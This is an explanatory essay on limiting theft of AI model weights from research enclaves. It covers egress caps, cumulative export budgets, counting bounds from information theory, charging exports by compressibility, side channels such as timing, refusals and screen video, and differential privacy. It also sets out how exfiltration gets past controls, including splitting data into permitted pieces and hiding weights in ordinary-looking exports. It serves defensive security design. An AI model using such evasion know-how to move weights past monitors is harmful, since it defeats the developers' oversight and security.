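# Adding up what researchers export from an enclave that holds model weights

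## Why exports from a weight enclave have to be added up

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the developer sets by training the model. Nearly everything the developer paid for is in those numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's involvement, monitoring or safety filters. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep the weights of their best models secret and sell only the models' answers.

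Some outside researchers nonetheless need to work on the weights directly. One way to allow this is a weight enclave, a secured computing environment that holds the weights and lets researchers run experiments but not freely carry data out. An export is anything that leaves the enclave with permission, such as a table of results, a plot, a log, or a file of raw numbers from inside the model.

Each export a reviewer checks is tiny compared with the weights. But researchers stay for months, and there may be many of them, so a patient thief can steal the weights in small pieces. The obvious remedy is to keep a running total of exports, though public security standards have barely begun to describe how to do this.

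### Why anyone needs to work beside the weights

Most people who test a model from outside send it prompts and read the replies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI that draws on 39 experts, classes this as AL1, or "black-box" access, the lowest of three levels. At AL2 the evaluator also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, and may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. At AL3 the evaluator has access to everything: the weights, architecture, training data, and activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into a reply.

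Interpretability research, the attempt to find out how a model reaches its answers, mostly consists of reading and altering activations, so it needs something close to AL3. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it has to happen where the weights are. Auditors also have reason to want access to a model's internals, because black-box tests can mislead them about cause and effect. Hurel and colleagues report this from earlier work by Stephen Casper and others, explaining that the tester sees which inputs go with which outputs but knows little about the model's design. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to giving independent evaluators access to internal components where appropriate.

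The simplest way to give such access is to send trusted researchers a copy. Meta did this with its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An enclave is meant to prevent such leaks.

The most relevant design here is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March 2026 by a non-profit task force that works with AI laboratories and security specialists. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the level of protection that might hold off a top-priority operation by the most capable states, which the draft describes as roughly a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Each weight enclave sits in one building, on an isolated part of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Any training, ordinary use of the model, fine-tuning or interpretability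 work that touches the weights directly takes place inside the enclave. Only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and interactive coding is forbidden.

The proposal is meant mainly for a developer's own automated research, though the same isolation would also work for visiting researchers. The ban on interactive coding would be especially hard on visitors, because much interpretability work involves looking at some activations, having an idea, and looking again. If every new script has to wait for testing and a signature, researchers have one more reason to export raw data in bulk and explore it outside the enclave.

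### The argument for a narrow exit

Weights are unusual among secrets because they are so big. A list of passwords or a set of design documents can be sent over almost any connection in seconds. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 16 bits, takes up two terabytes. Sending that much data takes 27 minutes over a fast data-centre line of 10 gigabits per second, but 185 days over a line of one megabit per second. The files researchers legitimately want to export, such as accuracy figures or a chart, are often only a few kilobytes or megabytes, so a slow line carries them well enough.

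This is the argument for an egress cap, a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, often built into the hardware. A major advantage is that it works even if nobody recognises the thief. An intruder who has taken over every computer in the enclave still has to send the weights out through the same rate-limited connection.

The value of the delay depends on how likely the defender is to discover the theft before it finishes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the thief faces a fixed chance p of discovery each day, so the chance of stealing the whole model over T days without being discovered is (1 − p)^T. If p is zero, the delay only postpones the loss. If p is one percent, a theft that lasts 185 days succeeds about 16 percent of the time, while one that lasts half an hour almost always succeeds.

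The same paper traces upload limits for models to Greenblatt, who in 2024 proposed limiting uploads from a developer's servers to the minimum that customers need. The proposal covered the servers that answer the public, not an enclave for researchers. Its most ambitious version limited the total amount uploaded. If all the text that customers ever receive amounts to less data than the weights, such a limit would prevent even a thief in full control of the servers from sending the weights out.

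Anthropic took up the idea the next year, in a different form. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" for the environments that hold its weights. These limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block a transfer when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very hard to finish a theft before somebody noticed. In the longer report that accompanied the release, it called the measure experimental and described it as a step towards networks with no outside connection. The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 as a way to make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to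 detect.

In a footnote to that report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it undertakes to stop at this level. It defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request access for a limited time. By that measure of access, the exclusion covers every researcher with an account in a weight enclave, including outside researchers, so Anthropic's egress limits are not a promise about them.

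Thiergart and colleagues go further than an alarm. Their draft puts the rate limit in hardware at the boundary of the enclave, where it is meant to hold even if an attempt to steal the weights goes unnoticed. They say the model must be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary; otherwise, an organisation needs other controls. To keep the necessary traffic small, they suggest doing more of the processing inside the enclave, for instance by aggregating results before sending them or by removing the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They leave open how low the limit should be, which depends on the size of the model and the threat.

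The draft also requires transfers too large for the limit to leave the enclave on encrypted physical media, under physical safeguards. The network hardware cannot measure data that leaves this way, so a complete total of exports would have to count it separately.

### Who keeps the total

Besides the hardware limit, Thiergart and colleagues ask for "bandwidth accounting", which they list with monitoring, searches for hidden messages and analysis of traffic patterns. The boundary rules only name this measure. They do not specify whether the account belongs to a person, a project or the whole model, what period it covers, or what happens when it is full.

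The same draft contains a rule similar to the missing one in its controls for AI chips. There, the drafters warn of "composition attacks", in which a hostile computer combines small, individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks confidential data. They want organisations to prevent this, for example with firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. The drafters had clearly considered the general problem of permitted steps adding up to a forbidden result, but at the enclave's exit they rely on the speed limit.

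RUSI's report comes closer to identifying the danger. Its risk matrix includes long-term access that enables "cumulative and persistent information extraction", rated medium. Oddly, that entry applies to people who query the model from outside, while the corresponding cell for people who can read the weights and activations is marked as not applicable. Hurel and colleagues list sensible controls against theft and lingering access: secure enclaves, environments that permit no export, logging and review of sessions, and credentials that expire automatically. They don't include a running total of what each evaluator or institution has taken. Banning exports would make a total unnecessary, but it would also leave researchers with nothing to publish.

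Anthropic's three statements describe speeds and alarms but don't mention totals per person or per month. So none of the three sources, the draft standard's exit rules, RUSI's list of controls and Anthropic's published account of its egress limits, explains how to add up exports across people and over months.

### Theft in permitted pieces

A limit on the size of each export is the easiest rule to write, but intruders have evaded such limits for years. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, last revised in September 2026, lists 21 groups, campaigns and tools that send stolen data in pieces or at a deliberately low speed. The espionage group LuminousMoth split its archives to get past a 5-megabyte limit. APT28, a Russian group, kept its pieces under one megabyte. The tool Helminth sends as few as 23 bytes at a time, hidden in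 the look-ups that computers make to find internet addresses.

Attackers can also evade detection by pattern. The catalogue's advice to defenders is to look for transfers of uniform size at regular intervals. The malware LunarWeb cuts larger files into parts of random size, between 384 and 512 kilobytes, which would defeat at least the check for uniform size.

All of those thieves were sneaking data past a monitor, but a researcher in an enclave has permission to export files. Reviewers expect files of roughly that size from the researcher every month. If the researcher hides stolen weights in ordinary-looking results, the daily chance of discovery, p, may be close to zero. The chance of escaping discovery, (1 − p)^T, then stays close to one however long the theft takes. The slowness of a theft protects the weights only if somebody is likely to notice it, or if the model would lose its value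 before the theft was complete.

With a monthly export allowance for each person, splitting a large file into a hundred small ones doesn't let a researcher export more, because the allowance counts their total size. Whether this protects the model depends on how large the allowance is relative to the weights.

### A running example

The figures that follow are illustrative. They are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and they do not describe any actual enclave.

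A model with one trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes. *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* (Bartlett, 2026) describes Mistral Large 4, which has around a trillion parameters and which anyone may download. The smallest compressed version Bartlett mentions takes up 233 gigabytes.

A thief would also compress the weights, so the amount that matters is the payload, the smallest number of bits from which they could rebuild a model good enough for their purpose. The example assumes a payload of 125 gigabytes, which is one bit per parameter and a sixteenth of the original size. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss, and the example assumes that a model hundreds of times larger could be compressed equally well.

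Fifty institutions with 20 researchers each have access to the enclave, a thousand people in all. Each researcher may export 100 megabytes a month, which is generous for charts and tables but fairly tight for raw data. If the model represents each word by 16,384 numbers at each stage of its computation, the activations for one word at one stage take up about 33 kilobytes. The monthly allowance covers about three thousand such sets, and an interpretability researcher could easily ask for more.

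| Who exports | Data per month | Time to export the 125 GB payload | Time to export all 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 100 MB | 1,250 months (104 years) | 20,000 months (1,667 years) |
| One institution (20 researchers) | 2 GB | 62.5 months (5.2 years) | 1,000 months (83 years) |
| All 50 institutions (1,000 researchers) | 100 GB | 1.25 months | 20 months |

A single researcher who used the full allowance every month would need 104 years to export as much data as the payload contains. The model will be obsolete long before then, so the allowance looks extremely safe for one person. A single institution would need a little over five years, which is uncomfortable but perhaps tolerable in a field that moves this fast. All thousand researchers together would need only about 38 days, with every one of them keeping to the rules. Even without compression, they could export the full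 two terabytes in 20 months.

These times are a worst case in which every exported bit carries part of the weights, no part is exported twice, and all the parts end up in one place, either because people cooperate or because one thief steals from all of them. An export that has to pass for a real chart has much less room for hidden data. If only a tenth of the exported bits carried stolen weights, the whole group would need a year and two weeks to export the payload, and at one percent it would need a little over ten years. Reviewers can reduce that fraction, but they would need to know roughly what it is before relying on it, and a thief has every reason to hide it.

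An egress cap at the boundary does not solve the problem either. A thousand researchers who can each export 100 megabytes a month can together export 100 gigabytes, an average of about 0.3 megabits per second. The cap must be at least that high for them to export what they have been promised. An intruder who used all of that capacity would need the same 1.25 months to take out the payload. To make that take ten years, the cap would have to fall to around 3 kilobits per second for all researchers combined, which would leave each of them about one megabyte a month, or some thirty sets of activations.

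Even then, the cap would limit only the rate of export. Ten years of exports at that rate would still add up to the payload, and exports could continue after that. An export budget instead limits the total amount that may ever leave, but it is restrictive. If the budget for the model were set just below 125 gigabytes and shared equally among the thousand researchers, each could export less than 125 megabytes in all. They would use that up in five weeks at the example's monthly allowance.

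## What a count of exported bits proves

An export budget relies on the idea that a billion bits of exports cannot contain a trillion bits of weights, and this idea can be made into a theorem. The theorem holds no matter who the thief is or how many accomplices pool their exports. But it limits only the amount of information that leaves, and even a small amount can be valuable.

### Two ways to measure a leak

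Let W stand for the weights and T for the transcript, which means everything that has left the enclave, including the length and timing of each export and any refusals. Outsiders do not know W, so they can only treat some values as likelier than others. Entropy measures their uncertainty in bits:

H(W) = Σ P(w) × log2(1/P(w))

The sum runs over every value w that the weights might have. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a string of n tosses has n bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which reading the transcript reduces the uncertainty:

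I(W;T) = H(W) − H(W|T)

Here H(W|T) is the average entropy that remains once somebody has read T.

An average can hide a disaster, however. A thief only has to guess right once, and min-entropy leakage measures how much the transcript helps with that:

leakage = log2(chance of a right guess after seeing T ÷ chance of a right guess before)

If the leakage is ten bits, a correct guess has become 1,024 times more likely. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, credit the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith with this measure and with an example of why it matters. In the example, two programs read a secret of 800 random bits. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if the secret, read as a number, is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. A partial program always prints the first 101 bits. Measured by mutual information, the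 all-or-nothing program is slightly safer, because it leaks about 100.2 bits on average and the partial program leaks 101. Yet the all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, whereas a thief who sees the partial program's output still has to guess the other 699 bits.

*Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* notes that specialists have long argued over which of two measures of leakage to use. The designer of an export budget doesn't have to choose between them, because the number of possible transcripts sets an upper limit on both.

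### The counting bound

If the transcript can take at most 2^B different values, seeing it raises a thief's chance of guessing the weights by a factor of at most 2^B. The mutual information between the transcript and the weights is at most B bits.

A transcript of B bits multiplies a thief's chance of success by at most 2^B. A thief without the transcript can pick one of the 2^B possible transcripts at random and proceed as if it were real. The pick is correct with probability 1/2^B, and the thief is then as likely to succeed as one who has the transcript. Guessing therefore succeeds at least 1/2^B times as often as having the transcript.

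For a thief who wants to guess W exactly, the same argument fits on one line:

chance with T = Σ_t max_w P(w, t) ≤ Σ_t max_w P(w) ≤ 2^B × max_w P(w)

For each transcript t, the thief guesses the most likely weights, w. The thief's chance of guessing correctly is the sum, over all possible transcripts, of the chance that the weights are w and the transcript is t. Each term is at most the chance that the weights are w, and there are at most 2^B terms.

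The limit on mutual information follows from its symmetry, because I(W;T) also equals H(T) − H(T|W). Since H(T|W) is never negative, the mutual information is at most H(T), and a variable with 2^B possible values has an entropy of at most B bits.

The comparison of the two thieves holds however success is defined. Issa and colleagues prove that the limit stays the same if the thief wants only some function of the secret, settles for an approximation, makes several guesses, or decides what to guess after seeing the output. So the limit covers theft of a payload as well as theft of an exact copy.

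The thief may also know a lot already. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008), a paper about making cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, covers this case. It uses min-entropy, which is log2(1/p) when the best available guess has a chance p of being right. A lemma in the paper shows that an output with at most 2^λ possible values lowers a secret's min-entropy by at most λ bits, whatever the attacker knew beforehand.

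A determined thief can reach the bound. *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs* (Boreale, 2014) notes that the leakage can equal the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, for example when a program uses no randomness and every value of the secret is equally likely. Smith's all-or-nothing program has 2^797 + 1 possible outputs, so a count assigns it just over 797 bits, even on the runs when it prints only 1. The count assigns the partial program 101 bits, so it ranks the two correctly, unlike mutual information.

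In the running example the payload is 125 gigabytes, or a trillion bits. Suppose that figure is right, so that a blind attempt to rebuild the model succeeds with a chance of one in 2^1,000,000,000,000. After 100 gigabytes of exports, the chance is still at most one in 2^200,000,000,000, which is effectively zero. It stays below one in a million until the exports come within 20 bits of the payload. At the full trillion bits the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. A budget therefore has to be smaller than the payload, but by this arithmetic only slightly smaller. A real budget needs a large safety margin because the size of the payload is uncertain.

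*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same count to weights hidden in a chatbot's replies, assuming the thief has no side channel such as timing.

### Adaptive exports and many recipients

Researchers choose their next experiment after seeing the results of the last, and a thief could do the same. The possible histories form a tree. Each export is a fork with one branch for each possible value, and a complete transcript is a path from the root to a tip. If the first export has at most 2^b₁ possible values, the next at most 2^b₂, and so on, the tree has at most 2^(b₁ + b₂ + …) tips. The total number of bits therefore bounds the number of possible transcripts, even when someone uses each result to plan the next request. The limit on an export may depend on earlier exports, as long as the enclave sets it before the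 experiment runs.

Programs, prompts and questions sent into the enclave add nothing to the count. They depend only on earlier exports and on what the researchers already know, so they add no forks to the tree. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far text can be compressed, relies on this in one of its designs. A small model sends questions to a large, protected one over a fast one-way link, and only the yes/no answers that come back count towards the limit.

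The number of recipients does not matter either. T contains what everybody received, so if all thousand researchers in the running example pool their exports, they have only T. No analysis of T can add information about W that T did not contain. But the count has to include everybody's exports, not just one researcher's.

The proof uses only the number of possible transcripts, so it holds regardless of which programs produced them or why. It covers a bribed researcher, an honest researcher with a hacked laptop, and hostile code that nobody has noticed. The drawback of this generality is that an honest chart adds as much to the count as a stolen fragment of the same size.

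### What belongs in the count

The bound holds only if the count includes everything that outsiders can observe. If the enclave could behave in N observably different ways, somebody inside can send up to log2(N) bits by choosing among them.

The length, timing and order of exports add little to the information that a large file's contents can carry. Suppose a researcher exports one file a month of up to 100 megabytes, which is 800 million bits. The file's length in bytes can carry about 27 more bits, and the second at which it leaves during the month can carry about 21. If the researcher splits the file into 20 different ones, their order can carry another 61.

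However, signals such as timing can carry far more information than a small export itself. A program that answers yes or no sends one bit, but if it can also choose which microsecond of an hour to answer in, the timing can carry almost 32 more. Real attackers use such signals. Issa and colleagues describe how earlier researchers timed the keystrokes in an encrypted remote session and cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, which is equivalent to learning about eight bits.

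Refusals count for the same reason. If a reviewer can either approve a file or refuse it for one of seven standard reasons, the researcher learns which of eight outcomes occurred, which is three bits, even if no file leaves the enclave.

An enclave can easily remove most of these choices by releasing files at fixed hours, padding each file to one of four standard sizes (so its size carries at most two bits), and giving no reasons for refusals.

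Remote screens are a bigger problem. If researchers sit outside the enclave and view their work through a video link, the video is an export. At one megabit per second, an eight-hour day of video comes to 3.6 gigabytes, or 36 times the monthly allowance in the running example. In 35 working days, one researcher's screen could carry as much data as the payload. The export budget therefore proves very little if it leaves out screen video, even if the enclave checks every file.

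### Charging by size or by predictability

The simplest way to count an export is by its raw size, plus a few bits for the choices around it. Anybody can check this count, and the enclave does not have to interpret the file. But raw size often overstates how much information an export can carry. A spreadsheet may use 64 bits to store an accuracy score. If the researcher has agreed to round scores to a tenth of a percentage point, there are only 1,001 possible values, and ten bits are enough.

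Written text is much more predictable than its size suggests, so it can be compressed. A good compressor combines a predictor with a coder. The predictor assigns every possible file x a probability q(x), and the coder gives x a codeword about log2(1/q(x)) bits long, so likely files get short codewords. A file with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,024 gets a codeword of about ten bits.

The enclave can charge this length instead of the raw size, and the counting bound still holds. The reason is the Kraft inequality. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the lengths ℓ(x) of the codewords satisfy

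Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1

For the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, the sum of 2^(−length) is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Each file counted at B bits or fewer contributes at least 2^(−B) to a sum that cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 2^B such files, which is enough for the counting bound. In a series of exports, the predictor can take the earlier ones into account, and the counts then add up to the length of a codeword for the whole transcript.

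The proof holds even if the predictor is bad. A bad predictor counts too many bits for honest researchers' exports, but it does not let a thief take out more than the budget. Compressed weights look like noise to a predictor of English, so they count for about their full size or more. A thief might instead hide weights in fluent prose, where each page counts for fewer bits. But the hidden data is carried by the choice of page, and only a limited number of possible pages have such a low count, which limits how much data each page can hide.

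The enclave must choose the predictor before the export exists. Otherwise, somebody could pick a predictor for each file that assigns that file a probability of 1, and the export would count as zero bits. Choosing among ten predictors after seeing the file is acceptable if the researcher's count includes an extra log2(10), or about 3.3, bits for the choice.

The predictor must also not depend on the secret weights W. This rules out using the model itself, even though it is the best predictor of its own text. If a predictor built from W gave a probability of one half to a file containing W, the enclave would count the export of the entire model as one bit.

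How much compression would shrink researchers' exports depends on what they export. Rinberg and colleagues tested predictors by compressing real conversations between people and chatbots. With Mistral-7B, a small public language model, the compressed text was 0.18 of its original size. They then trained ten adapters, small add-ons that each tune the model to one topic, such as computer code or role-play. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). The ratio for gzip, a common compressor, was 0.77, or 0.44 when the original size was measured another way.

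When the software chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone, it picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10. Choosing this way is the cleanest arrangement for an export budget because the prompt came from outside, so the choice reveals nothing about the weights and uses none of the budget.

The savings vary with the material. On code, the right adapter cut the ratio from 0.28 to 0.10. On Wikipedia articles, which are full of names and dates, adapters cut it only from 0.176 to 0.148. When Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the ratio was between 0.034 and 0.039, about half what it had been without rewriting. Each character of the rewritten text was harder to predict, but the text was much shorter.

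*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg's blog post about the work, converts the compression ratios into days of delay. If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day and its model takes up a terabyte, an outgoing limit just high enough for the text delays a theft by one day. Compressing the text with the plain predictor extends the delay to about five days, and using the adapters extends it to about ten. In the running example, each researcher's lifetime share of 125 megabytes would, with compression, cover more than a gigabyte of chat-like text.

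Interpretability researchers would gain less from counting bits by predictability, since the last digits of activations are close to noise. The experiments did not include such data. Under this method, written reports would probably add almost nothing to the total, and bulk data would add about as much as before.

### Why estimated information is the wrong charge

A third way to charge for exports is to estimate the mutual information between each one and W and add up the estimates, but the total can be zero even when the exports together reveal all of W. This seems fairer than the two charges above, which ignore what an export has to do with the weights. A table of benchmark scores surely reveals less about W than a file of raw weights of the same size.

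Let R be a string as long as W, with each bit set by an independent coin toss. The operation xor compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If W is 1011 and R is 0110, then W xor R is 1101. Applying xor with R again restores W.

R alone says nothing about W, because it is pure chance. W xor R alone says nothing either. Whatever W is, each possible result comes from exactly one R, and every R is equally likely, so every result is equally likely too. In symbols:

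I(W; R) = 0 and I(W; W xor R) = 0, but I(W; R and W xor R together) = H(W)

Two exports that would each count as zero bits reveal the whole secret when combined. Counting raw size avoids this undercount. If W is n bits long, the two strings total 2n bits, twice as many as exporting W directly. A predictor fixed in advance would give about the same total, since both strings look like noise.

In principle there is a repair. The chain rule for mutual information is

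I(W; T₁ and T₂) = I(W; T₁) + I(W; T₂ | T₁)

The last term is what the second export reveals to someone who already has the first. A ledger (the record that charges each export to a budget) could charge that amount, and it would then charge the full H(W) for W xor R if R had already left. But the enclave would have to work out what each export reveals beyond everything anyone has already exported.

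Experiments could not measure how much an enclave leaks. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate their worst-case version of leakage grows at least in proportion to 1/θ, where θ is the probability of the secret's least likely value. For a secret of 100 random bits, 1/θ is already about 10^30. An enclave has only one set of weights to observe, and those weights contain trillions of bits. Differential privacy, the subject of the next section, avoids this problem by requiring a limit on each release that holds whatever the earlier releases were.

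### Copies cost less than their sum

Adding up export sizes can also overstate a leak. Suppose all fifty institutions export the same one-megabyte table of test scores. The sizes add up to 50 megabytes, but a thief who has one copy learns nothing from the contents of the other 49. The full transcript can hold no more information than one table plus the few bits that record who asked for a copy and when.

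A predictor that takes earlier exports into account can automatically count fewer bits for an exact copy of an earlier file, by treating such a copy as likely. The ledger can also use a simpler rule that counts one bit for whether a file is new or a copy and, for a copy, adds only the bits needed to identify the original. With a million earlier exports, identifying the original takes about 20 bits. This rule satisfies the Kraft inequality, so the counting bound still holds.

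The discount should apply only to a total for the whole model, which already counts the original. An institution that receives the table for the first time learns a megabyte of information, so a total for that institution alone should include all of it.

Adding up mutual information can thus give a total that is too low, as with R and W xor R, or too high, as with copies. Adding up sizes or codeword lengths can only err by giving a total that is too high. That is the safer error for a security limit, though it reduces how much honest researchers can export.

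### What the count leaves open

A budget of B bits does not restrict which B bits leave. The chance of guessing a secret after the exports is at most 2^B times the chance before, but for a short secret that limit soon exceeds 100 percent and so rules nothing out. In the running example, one researcher's monthly allowance of 800 million bits could hold any password, a lot of source code, or a description of how the developer trained the model, which may be worth more to a competitor than a large part of the weights. Only people or software that inspect the content can stop such leaks.

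Even for the weights, the bound is only as good as the estimate of the payload's size, which is the length of the shortest description of the weights given everything the thief already has. A related public model can make that description much shorter. Developers often make a specialised model by adding a small adapter to a public one. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts the size of such an adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. If the secret in the enclave were a 100-megabyte adapter for a public model, a single researcher could export all of it in one month without exceeding the allowance.

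A payload can also shrink while the budget is running. The developer may release a smaller sibling of the secret model or publish a paper that explains part of its design. Either could leave a thief with less to steal without adding anything to the ledger. An export total that was safe in January could therefore be too high by June, and the enclave cannot retrieve what researchers have already exported.

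Compression research can only put an upper limit on the size of the payload a thief needs. If Brown and colleagues' method works on a model of this size, 125 gigabytes would be enough, but 60 gigabytes might be enough too. The payload also doesn't have to consist of weights. A thief with plenty of computers might prefer to take a smaller set of exports and train a good imitation from them. A rival who can train an equally capable model alone needs no exports, so no export budget can prevent that. It is therefore sensible to set the budget at a small fraction of the best current estimate of the payload's size and lower it when the estimate falls. The choice of fraction is a matter of judgement, because no theorem gives a minimum payload size for a real model.

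The size of a legitimate export is also a poor guide to its value. In the experiment that gives their paper its title, Rinberg and colleagues test how much ten bits can help a small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 tries to solve a problem, then asks the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku tries again. By comparison, a full Opus answer to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, would average about 18,000 bits.

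However, Haiku might improve just by checking its own work. So the experimenters repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, so that nothing passed from the large model to the small one. The table shows the share of problems Haiku then solved, among those it first got wrong and Opus got right.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
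| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (multiple-choice science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

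Averaged over the eight tests, Haiku recovered about 32 percent of the problems when it had Opus's answers and about 30 percent when it didn't. Most of the improvement came from asking the questions. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus had answered yes to every question, and that confirmation was enough for Haiku to find its mistake. Opus's answers added much only in geometry, about nine percentage points.

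Even that figure may be too high, because the model answering the questions was given the correct solution. A variant withheld the solution and used a wider set of problems, including some that Opus could not solve. The average was then 22.0 percent with Opus answering and 21.9 percent with Haiku. The variant also split the questions into two rounds and let a judge stop early, so withholding the solutions may not explain the whole drop.

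The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits from a strong model help much on average. It does show that the benefit depends only loosely on the number of bits. A single "no" sometimes revealed the misreading that had made a solution wrong, while raising the number of questions from ten to a hundred brought only small and inconsistent gains.

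## How differential privacy keeps a budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that published results barely depend on any one record in a dataset. Four computer scientists introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose data go into statistics. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. In *Differential privacy*, Dwork, one of the four, credits its success to the ability to calculate the total privacy loss from many releases. A ledger of exports needs similar rules for calculating the total that many exports reveal.

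### Two harmless counts

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer that pays for its employees' health care and receives regular summaries, such as the number of employees being treated for cancer. Suppose the count rises from 212 on Monday to 213 on Tuesday, and the only change in the workforce is one new employee. Neither count identifies anyone, but the employer can infer from the difference that the new employee probably has cancer.

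Checking each summary separately would not prevent this, because each one is harmless on its own. Steinke's remedy is to add a separate random number to each count before releasing it. The employer might then see 220 on Monday and 205 on Tuesday, and the difference would come mostly from the random numbers.

### The definition

Let M be a program that reads a dataset and releases a result that depends partly on chance. Two datasets are neighbouring inputs if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible results,

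P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make a result at most 10.5 percent more likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee.

The number δ allows for rare failures, and it should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition* gives the example of a program that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it. This program satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it exposes somebody every time it runs. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) gives ε = 0.1 and δ = 2^−60 as typical choices. The case where δ is zero is called pure differential privacy.

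The guarantee depends on which inputs count as neighbours. Vadhan and Wang call two datasets neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Other researchers call them neighbours if replacing one record does so. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a program with a loss of ε under the first convention can have a loss of up to 2ε under the second. A published ε therefore means little unless the publisher also states the convention.

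### A worked example with Laplace noise

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number z drawn with probability density

(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b)

Values of z near zero are the most likely, and positive and negative values are equally likely. The scale b is the sensitivity of the answer divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that the true answer can change between neighbouring inputs. One person can change a count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1 the scale is 10. Half of all draws then lie within 7 of zero, and about 5 percent lie more than 30 away.

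Suppose the employer receives a noisy count of 220 on Tuesday. If the new employee has cancer, the true count is 213 and the noise was 7, which has a density of 0.0248. If not, the true count is 212 and the noise was 8, which has a density of 0.0225. The ratio is 1.105, or e^0.1. Any released number above 213 gives the same ratio, any number below 212 gives its inverse, and numbers in between give a ratio closer to 1. An employer who had put the chance that the employee has cancer at 1 percent would now put it at 1.1 percent.

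The price is accuracy. An error of 7 hardly matters in a count of 20,000, but it makes a count of three useless.

### Why losses can be budgeted

Processing a released result further cannot increase its privacy loss unless the processing uses the original data again. If somebody applies a function f to the result, the output is in a set S exactly when the original result is in the set of values that f maps to S, and the definition of differential privacy already covers that set. So a ledger can record the privacy loss when a result is released, with no further entries for what people do with the result later.

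The guarantee also holds whatever an attacker already knows. For pure differential privacy, the rule for updating beliefs makes this easy to see:

odds after the release = odds before × P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y]

Here y is the released result. Prior knowledge affects only the odds before the release, and the ratio always lies between e^−ε and e^ε. An employer who knows every other employee's medical history still learns almost nothing about the new employee's. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* states that the guarantee holds "for any individual and any dataset".

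Differential privacy does not stop people from learning general facts, however. If a study shows that asbestos causes cancer, an employer can draw conclusions about a new employee who used to work with asbestos. The study would have shown the same thing without that employee's record, so this does not count as a privacy loss.

Finally, losses add up in a predictable way. If one release can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and another by at most e^ε₂, the two together can change them by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This is basic composition:

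total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k and total δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

An analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but each release must use fresh randomness so that its limit still holds for someone who has seen the earlier results. The earlier pair of exports, R and W xor R, fails this condition. Once R is public, W xor R reveals W exactly, so no finite ε limits what the second export reveals.

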